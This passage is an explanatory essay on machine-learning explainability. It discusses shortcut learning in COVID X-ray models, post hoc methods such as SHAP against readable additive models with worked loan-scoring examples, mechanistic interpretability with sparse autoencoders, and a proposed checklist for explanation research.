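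In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers that show left and right on the image, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output much more than swapping other patches of the same size. Heatmaps correctly highlighted the markers, but they highlighted the lungs in the same way, so people needed knowledge of medicine and of the data to see which one the networks should not have relied on. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

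Oh and Jin then suppose sick people are positioned differently from healthy ones in every hospital researchers can test. A model that uses posture and a model that uses the lungs would make the same predictions everywhere, so collecting more X-rays wouldn't distinguish them. An X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them, but somebody would have to suspect posture first and create the case on purpose.

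Finally, they imagine a model that is right about every possible case. Two calculators can both multiply correctly even if one adds repeatedly and the other looks up the answer in a table. Similarly, a model could predict every case of a disease correctly through steps that have nothing in common with how the disease works. Requiring the model to have a realistic structure would help, but the scientist would then be supplying that part of the answer herself.

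This last argument would apply to any theory that people judged only by its predictions, not just to machine learning. Theories in physics usually have other support, and Oh and Jin argue that explaining a model doesn't provide any. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses worth testing. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more optimistic. It argues that imperfect post hoc methods can give justified scientific understanding, though it admits that researchers rarely have a correct explanation to compare them with. On either view, a biologist who finds a gene at the top of a SHAP chart still needs to run an experiment.

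### Rudin's case for readable models

If black boxes are this hard to explain correctly, perhaps we should stop using them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in 2019 in the case of high-stakes decisions. Her first reason is that post hoc explanations "must be wrong" because they can't match the model completely. Afroogh and colleagues make the same argument, but an incomplete explanation can still be correct.

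Rudin's other reason is more practical. She argues that for many uses a readable model is about as accurate as a black box, although many people assume it must be less accurate. A bank in that situation gains nothing from the black box and risks explaining it wrongly. Afroogh and colleagues say that readable models became something of an afterthought once DARPA's programme brought post hoc methods into the mainstream.

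Readable models can be much more flexible than the bank's scorecard. A generalised additive model gives each feature a curve of any shape and adds up the results:

score = starting value + f₁(income) + f₂(late payments) + …

Suppose the bank fits such a model and again requires 70 points for a loan. The starting value is 50. The income curve rises by 1 point per €1,000 up to €40,000 and is flat after that. The late-payment curve subtracts 4 points for one late payment and 24 for two. The refused applicant, who earns €38,000 and has paid late twice, gets 50 + 38 − 24 = 64 points, the same as before. But now the curves show that no rise in income would get her the loan, because income can add at most 40 points, which would bring her to 66. With one fewer late payment, she would have 84.

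SHAP with marginal values would give each feature a score equal to the height of its curve at her value minus the curve's average height. These scores would be correct, but they wouldn't show that the income curve goes flat at €40,000. The curves show what the model does for every applicant, so two models that behave differently can't have identical curves, as they can have identical scores.

A purely additive model can't represent an interaction, but developers can add terms for pairs of features. The sickness model would then add 5 points for a fever and 5 for a cough, and subtract 8 if the patient has both. With these three numbers, the nurse could answer every question about the model, including the one about the cough that she got wrong with SHAP.

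The evidence on accuracy varies with the task. In a 2015 study that Páez describes, Letham and colleagues predicted strokes with short lists of if-then rules, about as complex as the scoring systems doctors already use. The lists were about as accurate as support vector machines, a standard black box, and not much worse than random forests, which average many decision trees. Páez presents the lists as examples of surrogates. But they predict strokes directly rather than approximating a black box, so they are better evidence for Rudin's view that we may not need the black box at all. We can't tell from one medical task how often readable models will be this accurate. A bank can find out for its own loans by fitting both kinds of model to old records and comparing their accuracy on loans not used in the fitting.

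### Where readable models fall short

Correlated features can make a readable model misleading. The earlier model, for example, adds 11 for the bank's mark for past defaults and subtracts 10 for the credit bureau's identical mark. A reader would correctly conclude that the formula counts the bureau's mark in a customer's favor, but no real customer has one mark without the other. Additive models have this problem too, because a developer can raise one feature's curve and lower another's without changing any real prediction.

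If an additive model for pneumonia has a term that lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma, a doctor can see the term and ask the developer to set it to zero. But if the developer instead retrains the model without the asthma variable, related features such as asthma medication may lower the predicted risk in its place, and the fault will be harder to see.

Size is another difficulty. People can check any single line of a scorecard with 2,000 entries, but they can't keep the whole scorecard in mind. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) define readable models in a way that requires them to be simple enough for people to handle, which excludes many linear models. Even a short model can contain a black box if one of its features is a score from another company's secret model. The experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed that seeing how a simple model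 works can make people worse at noticing its errors.

For images and language, there may be no readable model available. A single pixel or word means little without the others, so a separate curve for each isn't much use. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer readable models where they are feasible, but say that nobody knows how to build readable versions of large language models, and that post hoc methods are often the only tools available. Rudin, the best-known critic of those methods, co-wrote the paper, but this concession doesn't weaken her argument about loans.

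### Looking inside the network

Another approach to large networks, called mechanistic interpretability, is to study their internal computations. Researchers try to find out how parts of a network, such as single neurons or layers, work together to carry out a procedure. Studying the insides of two calculators could distinguish the one that adds repeatedly from the one that uses a table, which SHAP can't do because it uses only a model's outputs.

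One widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a few active units out of a large set. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for a concept people can recognise. If they find a unit for unsafe advice, for example, they could try turning it down to change the model's behaviour. This would be a good test of understanding by Páez's standard, because it would show whether the explanation helps anyone correct the model.

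The results of this test have been disappointing so far. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which sparse autoencoders controlled models' behaviour less well than simpler methods did. They add that researchers haven't agreed on a definition of "concept", and that nobody has properly worked out how settings such as the number of active units affect what the explanation means. These problems with one tool don't show that internal analysis can't work. But even a complete account of a network's procedure would describe only the network, as Oh and Jin point out, so a scientist would still need separate evidence about the world.

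### What an explanation should have to show

Moshkovitz and colleagues think that explainability researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what the methods are for. They had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. A study with users appeared in 11% as well, possibly including some of the same papers. These figures are approximate, since the language model's answers matched the team's own on 88% of the 25 they checked.

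Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 71% had used attributions, although only 18% of the conference papers were about them. More than half had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, while 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it. About 24% had not checked faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Yet 76% found the methods at least moderately helpful. The sample is small, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have attracted people who like these methods.

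Deep learning also advanced through trial and error, with the theory coming later. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research is in a different position because it has no clear measure of progress, whereas deep learning had one in the growing accuracy of its predictions. The mixed results of the user experiments suggest that they are right.

They propose a checklist for papers on explanations. A paper should define precisely what is being explained and for whom, and make claims that an experiment could prove wrong. It should test faithfulness in a way that fits its goal, name a real use for the explanation, and test it with people in that setting. They allow an exception to faithfulness when users only want to know whether to rely on an output. They also warn that a faithful explanation can be useless, such as one showing a loan applicant that she would have been approved if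 she were younger.

The claim that SHAP "explains" the applicant's loan refusal is too vague, since it's unclear what result would prove it wrong. A much better claim is that she would have got the loan on the original scorecard with another €6,000 of income and everything else the same. This is precise, the bank can test it, and it concerns something she might be able to change. The bank would still have to find out whether applicants who receive such statements understand them and can act on them.
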